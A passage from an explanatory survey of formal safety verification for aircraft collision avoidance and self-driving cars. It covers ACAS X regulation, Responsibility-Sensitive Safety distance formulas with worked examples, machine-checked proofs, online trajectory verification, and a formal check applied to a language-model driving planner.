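In February 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that the FAA study whether the cut-off can safely be lowered and, if so, require airlines to fit the improved version. It also asked the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS. At the time of the accident report, no ACAS Xa system was in operation, although the standard had been complete since 2018. European regulators accepted it only in March 2025, and until then Boeing and Airbus would not install it because it could not be used in Europe. Airlines are still not required to switch.

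In September 2025, the standards committee behind ACAS X was already planning a report, due in June 2026, on reducing the cut-off while keeping nuisance alerts at an acceptable rate (RTCA, 2025). In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, NASA researchers Rorie and Sadler (2026) had 12 pilots talk through scenarios with a cut-off of 500 ft on approach and 400 ft on departure. All the pilots favoured lower limits, provided that nuisance alerts close to the ground did not increase significantly. The pilots worked from storyboards in online sessions, so their answers show what they would accept but are weak evidence of how they would react in flight.

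Congress took most of the year to agree on a law. The ALERT Act would give the FAA 180 days to evaluate lower cut-offs, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026). It would also require ACAS Xa on airliners by the end of 2031, or by the end of 2033 for upgrades to a revised standard, with possible extensions of up to two years. The NTSB had objected in February that an earlier text did not fully implement its recommendations on the cut-off. The House and Senate still had competing bills in late July, according to Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026). On 7 December, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) announced a final agreement between the two chambers. The agreed bill requires aircraft to carry ADS-B In, which receives the positions and speeds that other aircraft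 broadcast. ACAS X uses these data alongside its own transponder measurements.

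## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a proof reduced to a distance formula

For ACAS X, Jeannin and colleagues turned a proof about a climb advisory into a minimum distance between two aircraft. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua did something similar for cars at Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and rules for what a car must do when a distance becomes too short. The researchers did the proof once, on paper, so the car only evaluates the formulas and brakes when necessary.

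The formula for one neighbouring car takes about a dozen arithmetic operations. The program computes a limit on the car's acceleration for each neighbour separately and applies the strictest. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of neighbours, while a grid over all the cars' states grows exponentially. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose the rules carefully to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it would face contradictory requirements when the car in front braked, and the program would have to consider all the cars together.

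They argue that test driving cannot replace a proof. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the planning software. Even a billion hours without a fatal accident would be weak evidence, for the same reason that the learned intersection controller's 100 runs without a collision were.

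### The safe following distance

RSS calls a following distance safe if the rear car avoids a collision in the worst case that the model allows. In that case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model permits. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and may accelerate during that time. It then brakes at a guaranteed minimum rate until it stops.

1. During the response time, the rear car covers *v*_r *ρ* + ½ *a* *ρ*², where *v*_r is its speed and *a* its maximum acceleration.
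2. It is now driving at *v*_r + *ρa* and needs (*v*_r + *ρa*)² / (2*b*_min) to stop, where *b*_min is its minimum braking rate.
3. The front car, driving at *v*_f, covers *v*_f² / (2*b*_max) before it stops, where *b*_max is its maximum braking rate.

The safe distance is the sum of the first two minus the third:

*d* = *v*_r *ρ* + ½ *a* *ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρa*)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max)

If the result is negative, any gap is enough. Comparing the two stopping points is sufficient as long as *b*_min is smaller than *b*_max. The gap may grow at first if the front car is faster, but once the speeds are equal, the front car stays slower until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

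Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s. The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 3 m/s² during the response, and then brakes at its minimum rate of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m during the response and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25 = 43.2 m. If the rear car's minimum braking rate is 6 m/s² instead, it stops in 38.5 m, and the safe distance falls to 23.9 m.

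### How much depends on the numbers

The formula is exact, but its parameters are assumptions that somebody has to choose. The table shows the safe distance at 20 m/s for several choices.

| Response time | Acceleration during response | Rear car's minimum braking | Front car's maximum braking | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 23.9 m |
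| 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | unlimited | 68.2 m |
| 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32.0 m |

The last two rows use parameters from the literature. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, quotes the first set as an example. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses the second to analyse recordings of German motorway traffic. The second set's minimum braking rate was chosen so that the formula roughly matches a German rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 m and the formula 48.3 m.

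If a parameter is wrong, the proof no longer applies. Suppose a designer assumes 6 m/s² of braking and lets the car follow at 23.9 m, but the car manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road. In the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h. A crash is also possible if the front car brakes harder than assumed. If it brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started 43.2 m behind is 5 m too close and hits it at about 6 m/s. Such braking is plausible, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use 10 m/s² in another example.

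Choosing cautious values for every parameter lengthens the required distance and reduces road capacity. A lane of 4.5 m cars spaced 43.2 m apart carries about 1,500 cars an hour at 20 m/s, compared with about 2,500 at a distance of 23.9 m. If the front car's braking were assumed to be unlimited, every car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends a moderate value for the front car's maximum braking by comparison with human drivers, who don't expect the car ahead to brake like a race car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. They suggest separate values for wet or icy roads, and a shorter response time and stronger braking for self-driving cars than for human drivers.

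### Why a car that follows the rules never hits the car ahead

A situation is dangerous when the distance between the cars is shorter than the safe distance. Once it becomes dangerous, the rear car has *ρ* seconds to respond. The rear car must then brake at *b*_min or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the situation is dangerous.

The proof is an induction over stretches of time that each begin in a safe situation. The first begins when the car sets off, which the rules allow only if the distance is safe. No collision can happen while the distance stays safe, because a situation always becomes dangerous before the cars touch. At the moment it becomes dangerous, the gap is still exactly the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room to respond and brake to a standstill. So no collision occurs before the distance is safe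 again or the car has stopped. The next stretch begins when the distance is safe again or, if the car has stopped, when it next sets off, which again requires a safe situation.

For example, suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, 50 m apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.34 seconds the gap has shrunk to 49.5 m, and the safe distance has grown to 49.5 m because the front car is now slower. The rear car then has half a second to respond before braking at 4 m/s². If it holds its speed during that half second, it stops 8.2 m behind the front car. If it instead accelerates as hard as the model permits, it stops just as the bumpers meet.

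### Cars alongside, oncoming and crossing

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also has a formula for the sideways distance. It assumes the worst case, in which each car accelerates towards the other during the response time and then brakes its sideways movement to zero. With the motorway parameters above, including 1.5 m/s² for sideways acceleration and braking, two cars driving exactly parallel need about 1.1 m between them, plus a small margin for weaving within the lane. If one is already drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need about 1.8 m.

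The required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. Cars driving one behind the other are always too close sideways, so when the gap between them becomes too short, the rear car has to brake. Cars alongside each other are always too close lengthwise, so when the sideways gap becomes too short, they have to stop any sideways movement. If a car cuts in too closely, it has to stop moving over, and the car that was driving straight is not at fault.

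When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both have to brake. At 20 m/s each and with the parameters of the first example, the safe distance is 136 m.

At junctions, RSS gives one route priority. A car on the other route is at a safe distance if it can still stop before the crossing, even after accelerating during its response time. At 10 m/s, that takes 21.9 m with the same parameters. The distance is also safe, without either car needing to stop, if one car is far enough ahead of the other or if they cannot reach the crossing at the same time. Priority does not entitle a car to drive into another one. For example, if a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a car with a green light must brake if it has enough distance.

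The same pattern applies to pedestrians, with different parameters. If a person standing in a residential street can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s² with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a car must be able to stop at least half a metre away. For a person running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a distance of roughly 15 m, but their parameters yield only about 5 m.

RSS needs further assumptions to handle hidden road users. If a car had to allow at every blind corner for hidden cars travelling at any speed, it could never join a main road. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden cars stay below some speed limit, which depends on the road and on who has priority.

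### Blame and collisions

No car can avoid every collision. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a rule against getting into such situations would keep the car parked. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and makes up for reasonable mistakes by others. They take this standard from tort law, which requires people to exercise reasonable care when their actions could hurt others.

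In RSS, a car is responsible for a collision if it did not respond properly to the dangerous situation that preceded it. If every road user follows the rules, no collisions occur, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that this holds even when views are blocked. When nothing blocks the view, at least one of two colliding cars must have broken the rules. When something does, another driver's mistake can cause a collision for which neither car is responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary car, and the car behind, which could not see the obstacle, hits the stationary car. The car that swerved had failed to keep its distance but was not part of the crash.

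Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, object that RSS cannot give strong safety guarantees because it assumes that others follow common-sense rules, which they may not do in reality. How serious this is depends on the situation. When one car follows another, the proof rules out a collision assuming only that the front car brakes no harder than *b*_max and does not reverse. With an oncoming car, both drivers have to brake, and if one doesn't, the proof only establishes that the other is not to blame. The same is true when a car cuts in.

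RSS requires a car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing if it can do so without breaking the rules towards other cars, but no theorem guarantees that such a manoeuvre exists. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends this kind of rule to intersections, proves that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply. The proof assumes that they do, and this assumption has to be supported by other means.

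Pek and Althoff's own method checks planned trajectories against every legal motion of other road users. It also relies on traffic rules, although it adjusts its predictions when it detects a violation. They consider it an advantage that the method can show, after a collision, that another road user broke the rules. Mobileye makes much the same argument.

They also object that RSS has no formal specification, which makes it hard to check a car's trajectories while it drives. Later work has largely answered this objection for the following distance.

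### Proofs checked by machine

Traffic law rarely specifies a safe distance in numbers. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires only a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows down or stops. *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, 2019) quantifies this requirement and proves the result in Isabelle, the proof assistant that Linker used for lane changes. Rizaldi's model differs slightly from RSS because the rear car keeps a constant speed during the response time and then brakes fully.

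The proof divides all encounters into five cases according to where the two cars would stop. In four of them, the stopping positions and the positions at the end of the response time determine whether the cars collide. The remaining case includes encounters in which the rear car brakes harder than the front car, and comparing stopping positions can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the rear car drives at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². With a response time of 0.5 seconds, the rear car stops after 51.6 m and the front car after 50 m, which suggests that a gap of 1.6 m is enough. But if the gap is 5 m, the cars are only 2 m apart after the response time and the rear car is still 7 m/s faster, so they collide while both are moving. Rizaldi's formula for this case gives the correct distance of 9.1 m.

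The RSS formula has the same limit because its proof assumes that *b*_min is smaller than *b*_max. A designer could violate this condition by giving a self-driving car strong brakes and assuming that other cars brake gently.

Rizaldi's checker is sound and complete. If it accepts a distance, no collision occurs when the front car brakes fully, and if it rejects one, a collision occurs. These proofs use real numbers, which a computer can only approximate, so Rizaldi derived a second version that calculates with intervals guaranteed to contain the exact values. This version is still sound, but it may reject a safe distance if the intervals are too wide. Rizaldi ran it on an encounter from recorded US traffic, in which a car at 13.7 m/s followed another at 11.8 m/s with a gap of 20.4 m. Assuming a response time of 1 second, the checker confirmed the distance was safe.

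Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to prove that the RSS distances are safe for cars driving in the same direction and for oncoming cars. They also proved that the distances are as short as possible, since cars that start any closer together collide in the worst case. They showed that a simple controller does only what the proved model permits, and translated it into Python using rules that they proved correct, except for rounding errors.

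They derived a monitor from the same model. It compares each command with those the model allows. In a simulated test, a faulty controller accelerated for one time step too long and caused a collision. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, early enough that the proper response would have prevented the collision.

Strauss and Mitsch left the sideways distance to future work. Their proofs do not carry over to it directly, because a car has to stop before it can reverse but can change its sideways direction without stopping. Their model also leaves out tyre friction and slopes. A 5% descent reduces a car's braking by about 0.5 m/s². If braking falls from 4 to 3.5 m/s², the safe distance in the first example grows from 43.2 to 51.4 m.

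### Standards and human traffic

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the parameters to regulators, and a standard now covers part of that task. Standard 2846, from the engineering association IEEE, specifies a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). It is technology-neutral, so it does not prescribe RSS. IEEE published the standard in April 2022 and has since completed an amendment. IEEE (2024) added recommended practice 3321 on finding and validating values for these assumptions in a given scenario. Two developers can therefore consider the same assumptions and still arrive at different safe distances.

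Human drivers sometimes come closer than a cautious rule allows. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in a German recording were below the safe distance about 8% of the time, assuming a reaction time of 1 second. In both German and Chinese traffic, about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) analysed 14.3 million data points from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo. Slightly more than half of the drivers strictly kept the safety distance, and most of the others fell only a little short. Some apparent violations came from errors in the data, such as overlapping vehicles.

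Both studies take their distances from traffic rules, so the figures give only a rough idea of how often drivers would violate RSS with particular parameters. The lane-change figure matters most for blame. If it holds generally, other drivers will often cut in too closely in front of a self-driving car in dense traffic, and in those moments the proof no longer excludes a collision.

### Where RSS is used in 2026

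Strauss and Mitsch describe RSS as the basis of Mobileye's self-driving car. Mobileye sells its driving system to carmakers and plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a US city in 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*).

RSS can also supervise a human driver, as Mobileye proposed in *Vision Zero* (2019). Ordinary automatic emergency braking reacts when a collision is imminent. It might not brake if a car is driving at 10 m/s, 3 cm behind another driving at 9.99 m/s, because at those speeds they would take three seconds to touch. With the parameters of the first example, RSS requires a gap of 15.7 m and would brake until the gap was large enough.

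*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses RSS to assess driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle. Any delay in the connection adds to the response time. In the first example, an extra 0.1 seconds raises the safe distance from 43.2 to 46.9 m.

RSS can also be used to decide who was at fault in simulated accidents. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes it as unrealistic to expect all drivers to follow the RSS rules, but treats the rules as a way to assign responsibility. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays an encounter with the other car's path unchanged and replaces the car under test with a reference driver. RSS is one of three reference drivers but serves only as an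 additional check. The main one is a model based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping, chosen partly because it brakes gradually, as human drivers do, whereas RSS switches between safe and unsafe.

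## Checking every planned trajectory on a moving car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets distances to neighbouring cars but does not check the path a car is about to drive. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich developed a method that checks this path on board, several times a second. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes the basis of the method and a test on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

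In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff use a rough count to explain why their group does not verify offline. They describe ten other road users with four numbers each, five lanes with three each, and the ego vehicle with eight, for a total of 63 numbers. If each number can have only 20 values, there are 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², traffic situations, more than there are atoms in the universe. A car that verifies online only has to check the situation it is currently in.

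### An escape for every plan

The check works with any planner, including a neural network. In each planning cycle it goes through these steps:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory. It may assume that other road users do what they are most likely to do, for example keep their speed.
2. The program computes an occupancy set for every other road user, which contains all the positions that this road user can lawfully reach in each time interval.
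3. It finds the last moment on the intended trajectory at which the car can still get out of the way of all these sets. This moment is the time-to-react.
4. From there it plans an escape, called a fail-safe trajectory. The escape must avoid every occupancy set and end in an invariably safe state, one from which the car can stay free of collisions for all later time. Standing still in a suitable place is an example, and so is following another car at a safe distance.
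5. If it finds an escape, the car may drive the intended trajectory up to the time-to-react, with the escape attached to the end. If it doesn't, the car stays on the last trajectory that passed, including that trajectory's escape.

In normal driving the car never starts the escape, because it verifies a new trajectory first. This is a form of run-time assurance in which the planner is the primary controller and the program plans a new backup in every cycle.

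The proof is by induction over planning cycles. The car starts at rest, and its escape is to stay there. Suppose that in some cycle the car is following a verified trajectory. If the next proposed trajectory passes verification, the car switches to it. If the proposal fails, the car continues on the old trajectory, which ends in a permanently safe state. Either way, the car is on a verified trajectory in the next cycle.

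A late answer has the same effect as a failed check, so the proof doesn't require a worst-case execution time for planning new escapes. It requires only that the car can drive the escape it already has. Pek and colleagues therefore store that escape in redundant memory, where it survives a failure of the computer that plans the next one.

The induction proves legal safety, which *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines to mean that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The stored escape accounts only for lawful behaviour, so it may no longer be safe if another driver breaks a rule after the check. From the next cycle on, the program drops the broken rule for that driver and computes a larger set, but by then there may be no escape left.

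### The last moment to brake or swerve

The exact set of invariably safe states is too expensive to compute on board, so Pek and Althoff use a smaller set that lies inside it. A state belongs to the smaller set if the car is far enough from the obstacle ahead either to brake behind it or to swerve into the next lane. For braking, they use the safe distance that Rizaldi and colleagues verified in Isabelle. For swerving, the car needs the time

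*t* = √(2*w*/*a*) + *δ*

where *w* is the sideways distance to the next lane, *a* the sideways acceleration and *δ* the reaction time of the steering.

In the tests described below, the car was allowed to brake at 4 m/s² and to accelerate sideways at 8 m/s². The reaction time was 0.3 seconds for both, and the next lane was 3.5 m away. At 12.5 m/s, the car needs 23.3 m to stop, including the reaction time. Swerving takes 1.24 seconds, also including the reaction time, and the car covers 15.4 m while doing it. If a stationary obstacle is 80 m ahead, the car can therefore wait 4.5 seconds before it has to act, or 5.2 seconds if the next lane is free. Below about 7.5 m/s, braking takes less distance than swerving.

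Pek and Althoff start the escape as late as possible because designers generally want a safety system to intervene only when it must. The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up had the same aim. The late start leaves no margin if an assumption is wrong. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the swerve takes 20.3 m, and a car that started to swerve 15.4 m away would hit the obstacle.

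### Braking first, steering second

Planning an escape is an optimisation problem that is hard because obstacles make it non-convex. A problem is convex if the average of any two permitted solutions is also permitted. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths leads into it. Solvers for non-convex problems can get stuck on a poor solution, and their computing time is hard to predict. Convex problems with linear constraints and a quadratic objective have fast, reliable solvers.

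Pek and Althoff obtain two convex problems by planning motion along the lane first, then motion across it. In the first problem, the occupancy sets limit how far along the lane the car may be at each time step. These limits are linear, as are those on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The objective penalises harsh braking, which matters because the car may leave the escape after a second or two.

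The second problem takes the speeds from the first as given, which makes the steering equations linear as long as the car points roughly along the lane. The program covers the car's outline with three circles and computes how far each can move left or right at each time step without touching an occupancy set.

The required safe distance grows with the square of the speed, which a linear constraint can't express. Pek and Althoff replace the curve with straight segments that lie on or above it. With braking at 4 m/s² and a single segment from 10 to 15 m/s, the car keeps up to 0.8 m more distance than it needs. Segments that each span 1.5 m/s reduce the excess to 7 cm, but the solver takes longer with more segments.

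Planning in this order can miss an escape that needs closely coordinated braking and steering. To make this less likely, the program first tests whether braking alone is enough. If it isn't, the program works out the sideways acceleration needed to reach the next lane in time and reserves that much of the tyres' grip. For example, if the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the swerve needs 4.8 m/s², then 6.4 m/s² remains for braking. If the program still misses an escape, the car uses the previous one. The ride is then less comfortable and the car makes less progress, but the proof still holds.

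### A BMW with a planner built to misbehave

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series and describe three of them in detail. To show that the planner does not have to be trustworthy, they wrote a planner that picked random target speeds and swung the car from side to side with random frequency and strength.

| Situation | Car's speed | Escape | Escape begins after | Time for the check |
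|---|---|---|---|---|
| foam car standing in the lane, misbehaving planner | about 10 m/s | brakes and stops just in front of it | 7 s | 13 ms |
| car cuts in from the left and brakes hard | 12.6 m/s | swerves onto the shoulder | 3.25 s | 26 ms |
| pedestrian steps into the lane | 12.2 m/s | swerves into the left lane, then stops | 6.5 s | 23 ms |

The test car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. The car that cut in front of it was simulated. The pedestrian was a foam figure whose movement was simulated, and Pek and Althoff timed its step into the road so that the test car had to swerve. They measured the strongest sideways acceleration, 4.8 m/s², in the pedestrian experiment.

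The experiments are most informative about the induction's assumption that a real car can follow an escape trajectory planned with simplified equations. A complete proof also needs a bound on how far the car strays from its plan. Pek and Althoff explain how to add this bound, by enlarging the obstacles or by computing the car's own reachable set, but they do not include it in this work.

The occupancy sets also depend on chosen limits for how other road users move. In these tests, the sets allowed for other cars braking or accelerating at up to 5 m/s². A car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) that brakes at 8 m/s², the rate in the first example for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, stops in 7 m less than the sets allowed for. An ego vehicle that planned to stop at the edge of the set would hit that car. The sets also limited pedestrians to 2 m/s, so a child running into the road would soon be outside them.

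### Replaying human drives through Munich

A check that rejected almost every trajectory could avoid collisions by keeping the car stationary, so Pek and Althoff measured how often theirs would interrupt ordinary driving. In March 2019 they recorded four drives in afternoon commuter traffic on a 17 km route between two BMW sites in and near Munich. They then ran the check on the recordings, treating the human driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory. On average, computing the occupancy sets took 20.1 ms and planning the escape took 16.1 ms.

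Pek and Althoff report the drive with the most interventions, in which 6,056 of 6,157 checks found an escape and 101 (1.64%) did not. Since a drive lasted about 23 minutes, the failures add up to about 23 seconds. They then went through the failures by hand.

| Cause of the failed check | Number | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 | justified |
| measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | justified |
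| pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| program did not know the right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| solver found no escape although the situation was safe | 14 | unjustified |
| vehicle drove into a parking area outside the map | 7 | unjustified |

So 47 failures were justified and 54 were not, though the first count is a little generous. It includes 18 cases of uncertain measurements, in which the car could not rule out a collision and had good reason to be careful, but nobody was necessarily in danger. Only 29 failures, fewer than a third of the total, came from something a driver or pedestrian did.

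The largest group of unjustified failures occurred where other vehicles could turn across the car's path. The human driver had priority on most of the route, but the program assumed that an oncoming car might turn left at any time. Without these failures, the rate would have been 1.1%. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff have since put traffic rules for intersections into a form that motion planners can use. Adding right of way to the occupancy sets would make them smaller, but the proof would then also depend on other drivers giving way.

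The solver's 14 errors probably came from numerical inaccuracies in automatically generated code. One vehicle caused all seven failures at the parking area. When it left the mapped road, the program could no longer assign it to a lane and assumed it could drive anywhere.

The longest unjustified escape would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%, after which a new trajectory passed the check. Pek and Althoff conclude that passengers would hardly notice, but the braking could endanger a car following too closely. The program ignores cars behind in the same lane because the law requires them to keep their distance, though many drivers don't. If one of them hit the car after it braked unnecessarily, the braking would still count as legally safe. The car drove none of these escapes, so the replay can't show how often such collisions would happen.

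Pek, Manzinger and colleagues also used recordings of critical situations in real urban traffic. The simulated car drove only safe trajectories, even when its planner ignored other road users. This extends the result of the BMW experiments to unstaged traffic. According to the university's announcement, TUM (2020), the look-ahead is three to six seconds.

### Sets that grow until the road is full

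Fraichard, a robotics researcher at the French institute Inria, accepts that occupancy sets could guarantee safety in theory, but argues that in practice they grow so quickly that every position becomes potentially occupied and no safe trajectory exists. How quickly this happens depends on which motions the model allows. The table shows the set for a car that is driving at 10 m/s on a road with a limit of 13.9 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s².

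| Time ahead | Only the speed limit applies: radius of the set | Only the acceleration limit applies: radius of the set | Both apply and the car keeps its lane: length of lane covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7 m | 0.6 m | 1.3 m |
| 1 s | 14 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
| 2 s | 28 m | 10 m | 16 m |
| 5 s | 70 m | 63 m | 58 m |

After five seconds, the set covers more than 50 m of road under any of these assumptions, so the objection is correct for long look-ahead times. Pek, Koschi and Althoff concede that the sets can eventually block the whole drivable area. Their main reply is that a car doesn't have to verify its whole plan. An overtaking manoeuvre may take ten seconds, but the car verifies only the first part and an escape. As the car moves on, it measures the other cars again, each set starts again from a single position, and the next part of the plan often passes verification.

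The second reply is to assume that other cars obey traffic rules. The rules that Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume forbid a car to reverse in its lane, accelerate above a set speed or enter a lane with the opposite driving direction. Without the last rule, the ego vehicle could do little on a two-way road. An oncoming car one lane away could be in front of it after 1.2 seconds. To stop by then, with braking at 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle could drive at no more than 3.5 m/s (13 km/h).

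The ban on reversing makes much of the set's growth harmless. The rear edge of the set for a car ahead is where that car would be if it braked as hard as possible. In the example, the rear edge stops after 10 m while the front edge keeps moving forward. A following car only has to stay behind the rear edge, so the set's length doesn't matter. However, the growth does block the road where other vehicles can cross the car's path, and the largest group of failures in the Munich drive occurred there.

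Computing time is a separate difficulty, because the number of road users at a busy urban intersection can vary from a few to more than 100. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff describe a check that can stop at any time and still give a valid answer. It uses three models of how another vehicle moves: one limits only its speed, one limits its acceleration, and one assumes it follows its lane. Each model overapproximates the set of positions the vehicle can reach, so the positions common to all three sets still include every reachable one.

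The program starts with the crudest model, which is the quickest to compute. If the resulting set doesn't touch the ego vehicle's trajectory, the check is finished for that road user. Otherwise the program adds the next model and tests again. It also reuses sets from the previous cycle. A set computed a tenth of a second ago for a given future interval contains the set it would compute now, because new measurements only narrow the possibilities. Only the last interval needs a new computation, unless the other vehicle has broken a rule, which invalidates the old sets. If time remains, the program refines the sets for later use.

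Gruber and Althoff tested the check on two recorded scenarios, looking 1.7 seconds ahead. At an intersection with three other vehicles, it took 12 ms, about an eighth as long as the full computation. For a lane change on a motorway with two other vehicles, it took 3 ms and was 47 times faster. The vehicle that came closest at the intersection needed all three models, and for that vehicle the check was only 3.4 times faster. In dense traffic, where the car most needs a fast check, more vehicles are close, so the gain is probably smallest. Gruber and Althoff measured these times by stopping the program as soon as the trajectory passed. If the program goes on to refine every set, it ends up with the same sets as the full computation, so they grow just as fast.

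Fraichard proposes proving less, under the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." Passive motion safety guarantees only that the vehicle will be standing still if a collision happens. A vehicle can guarantee this even if it knows nothing about how others will behave, and if every moving road user did so, no collisions would occur. A passively safe car may still be hit while it stands, whoever is at fault, whereas a legally safe car may be moving when it is hit, but only after somebody else has broken a rule.

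### A language model as the planner

The check works with any planner, including one that often makes mistakes. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies it to a large language model that chooses driving actions. The program describes the traffic in words, and the model returns a ranked list of three actions, each combining a change of speed with a choice of lane. The program translates each action into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It then computes which states the car can reach while following the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If there are none, it rejects the action and tries the next one. If all three fail, the car follows an escape trajectory.

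In one example, the car approached traffic lights in a German town at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". The model's first choice, accelerating into the right lane, failed the check because the car ahead left no safe states after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, holding the speed in the right lane, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. It failed when Lin and colleagues also required the car to obey three traffic rules, because the car was already too fast to keep its distance without braking abruptly.

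A rejection proves that the car has no safe trajectory, but an acceptance doesn't quite prove that it has one, because the program overapproximates the ego vehicle's reachable set and may keep states that the car can't reach. Overapproximation is safe for the reachable sets of other road users, but not for the ego vehicle's. The guarantee therefore depends on the trajectory that a planner then finds inside the set, and on the escape maneuver that the program plans in parallel.

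Lin and colleagues tested the system in a motorway simulator, with 30 runs in each of three traffic settings. The table gives results for the hardest setting, four lanes of dense traffic. DiLu is an earlier driving system based on a language model.

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps spent on the fallback | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | none | 95 m |
| SANDRA, others do what is most likely | 73% | 7% | 94 m |
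| the same, with traffic rules | 97% | 25% | 68 m |
| SANDRA, others may do anything lawful | 100% | 7% | 89 m |
| the same, with traffic rules | 100% | 27% | 70 m |

With sets for the other vehicles, the car had no collision in any setting. It covered nearly as much distance as with most-likely predictions, so here the sets did not block the road, but they extended only 1.6 seconds ahead. Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance far more, mainly because the simulator usually placed the car too close to the one ahead, and the car first had to brake hard to restore the gap. Each run lasted only six seconds, so the 90 runs with each version amount to nine minutes of driving. The simulator's fallback was its ordinary command to slow down, with stronger braking, not a verified escape.

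The check took 33 ms on average, while GPT-4o, the cloud model Lin and colleagues used in the simulator, took 5.56 seconds to answer. At 50 km/h a car covers 77 m in that time. A small model on a local computer answered in 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions without a language model was faster than waiting for the model's answer. The language model therefore helps choose among actions, for example to match a driving style the passenger asks for, while the check provides the safety.

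### Faster sets and smaller sets

Researchers have also tried to replace the occupancy sets themselves. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that predicts a vehicle's reachable set one time step ahead. It was trained on a million examples from a conventional verification tool. The tool takes about 10 seconds per step, and the network takes about 0.1. In 200 simulated cases with one or two vehicles, the two methods always produced the same safety result.

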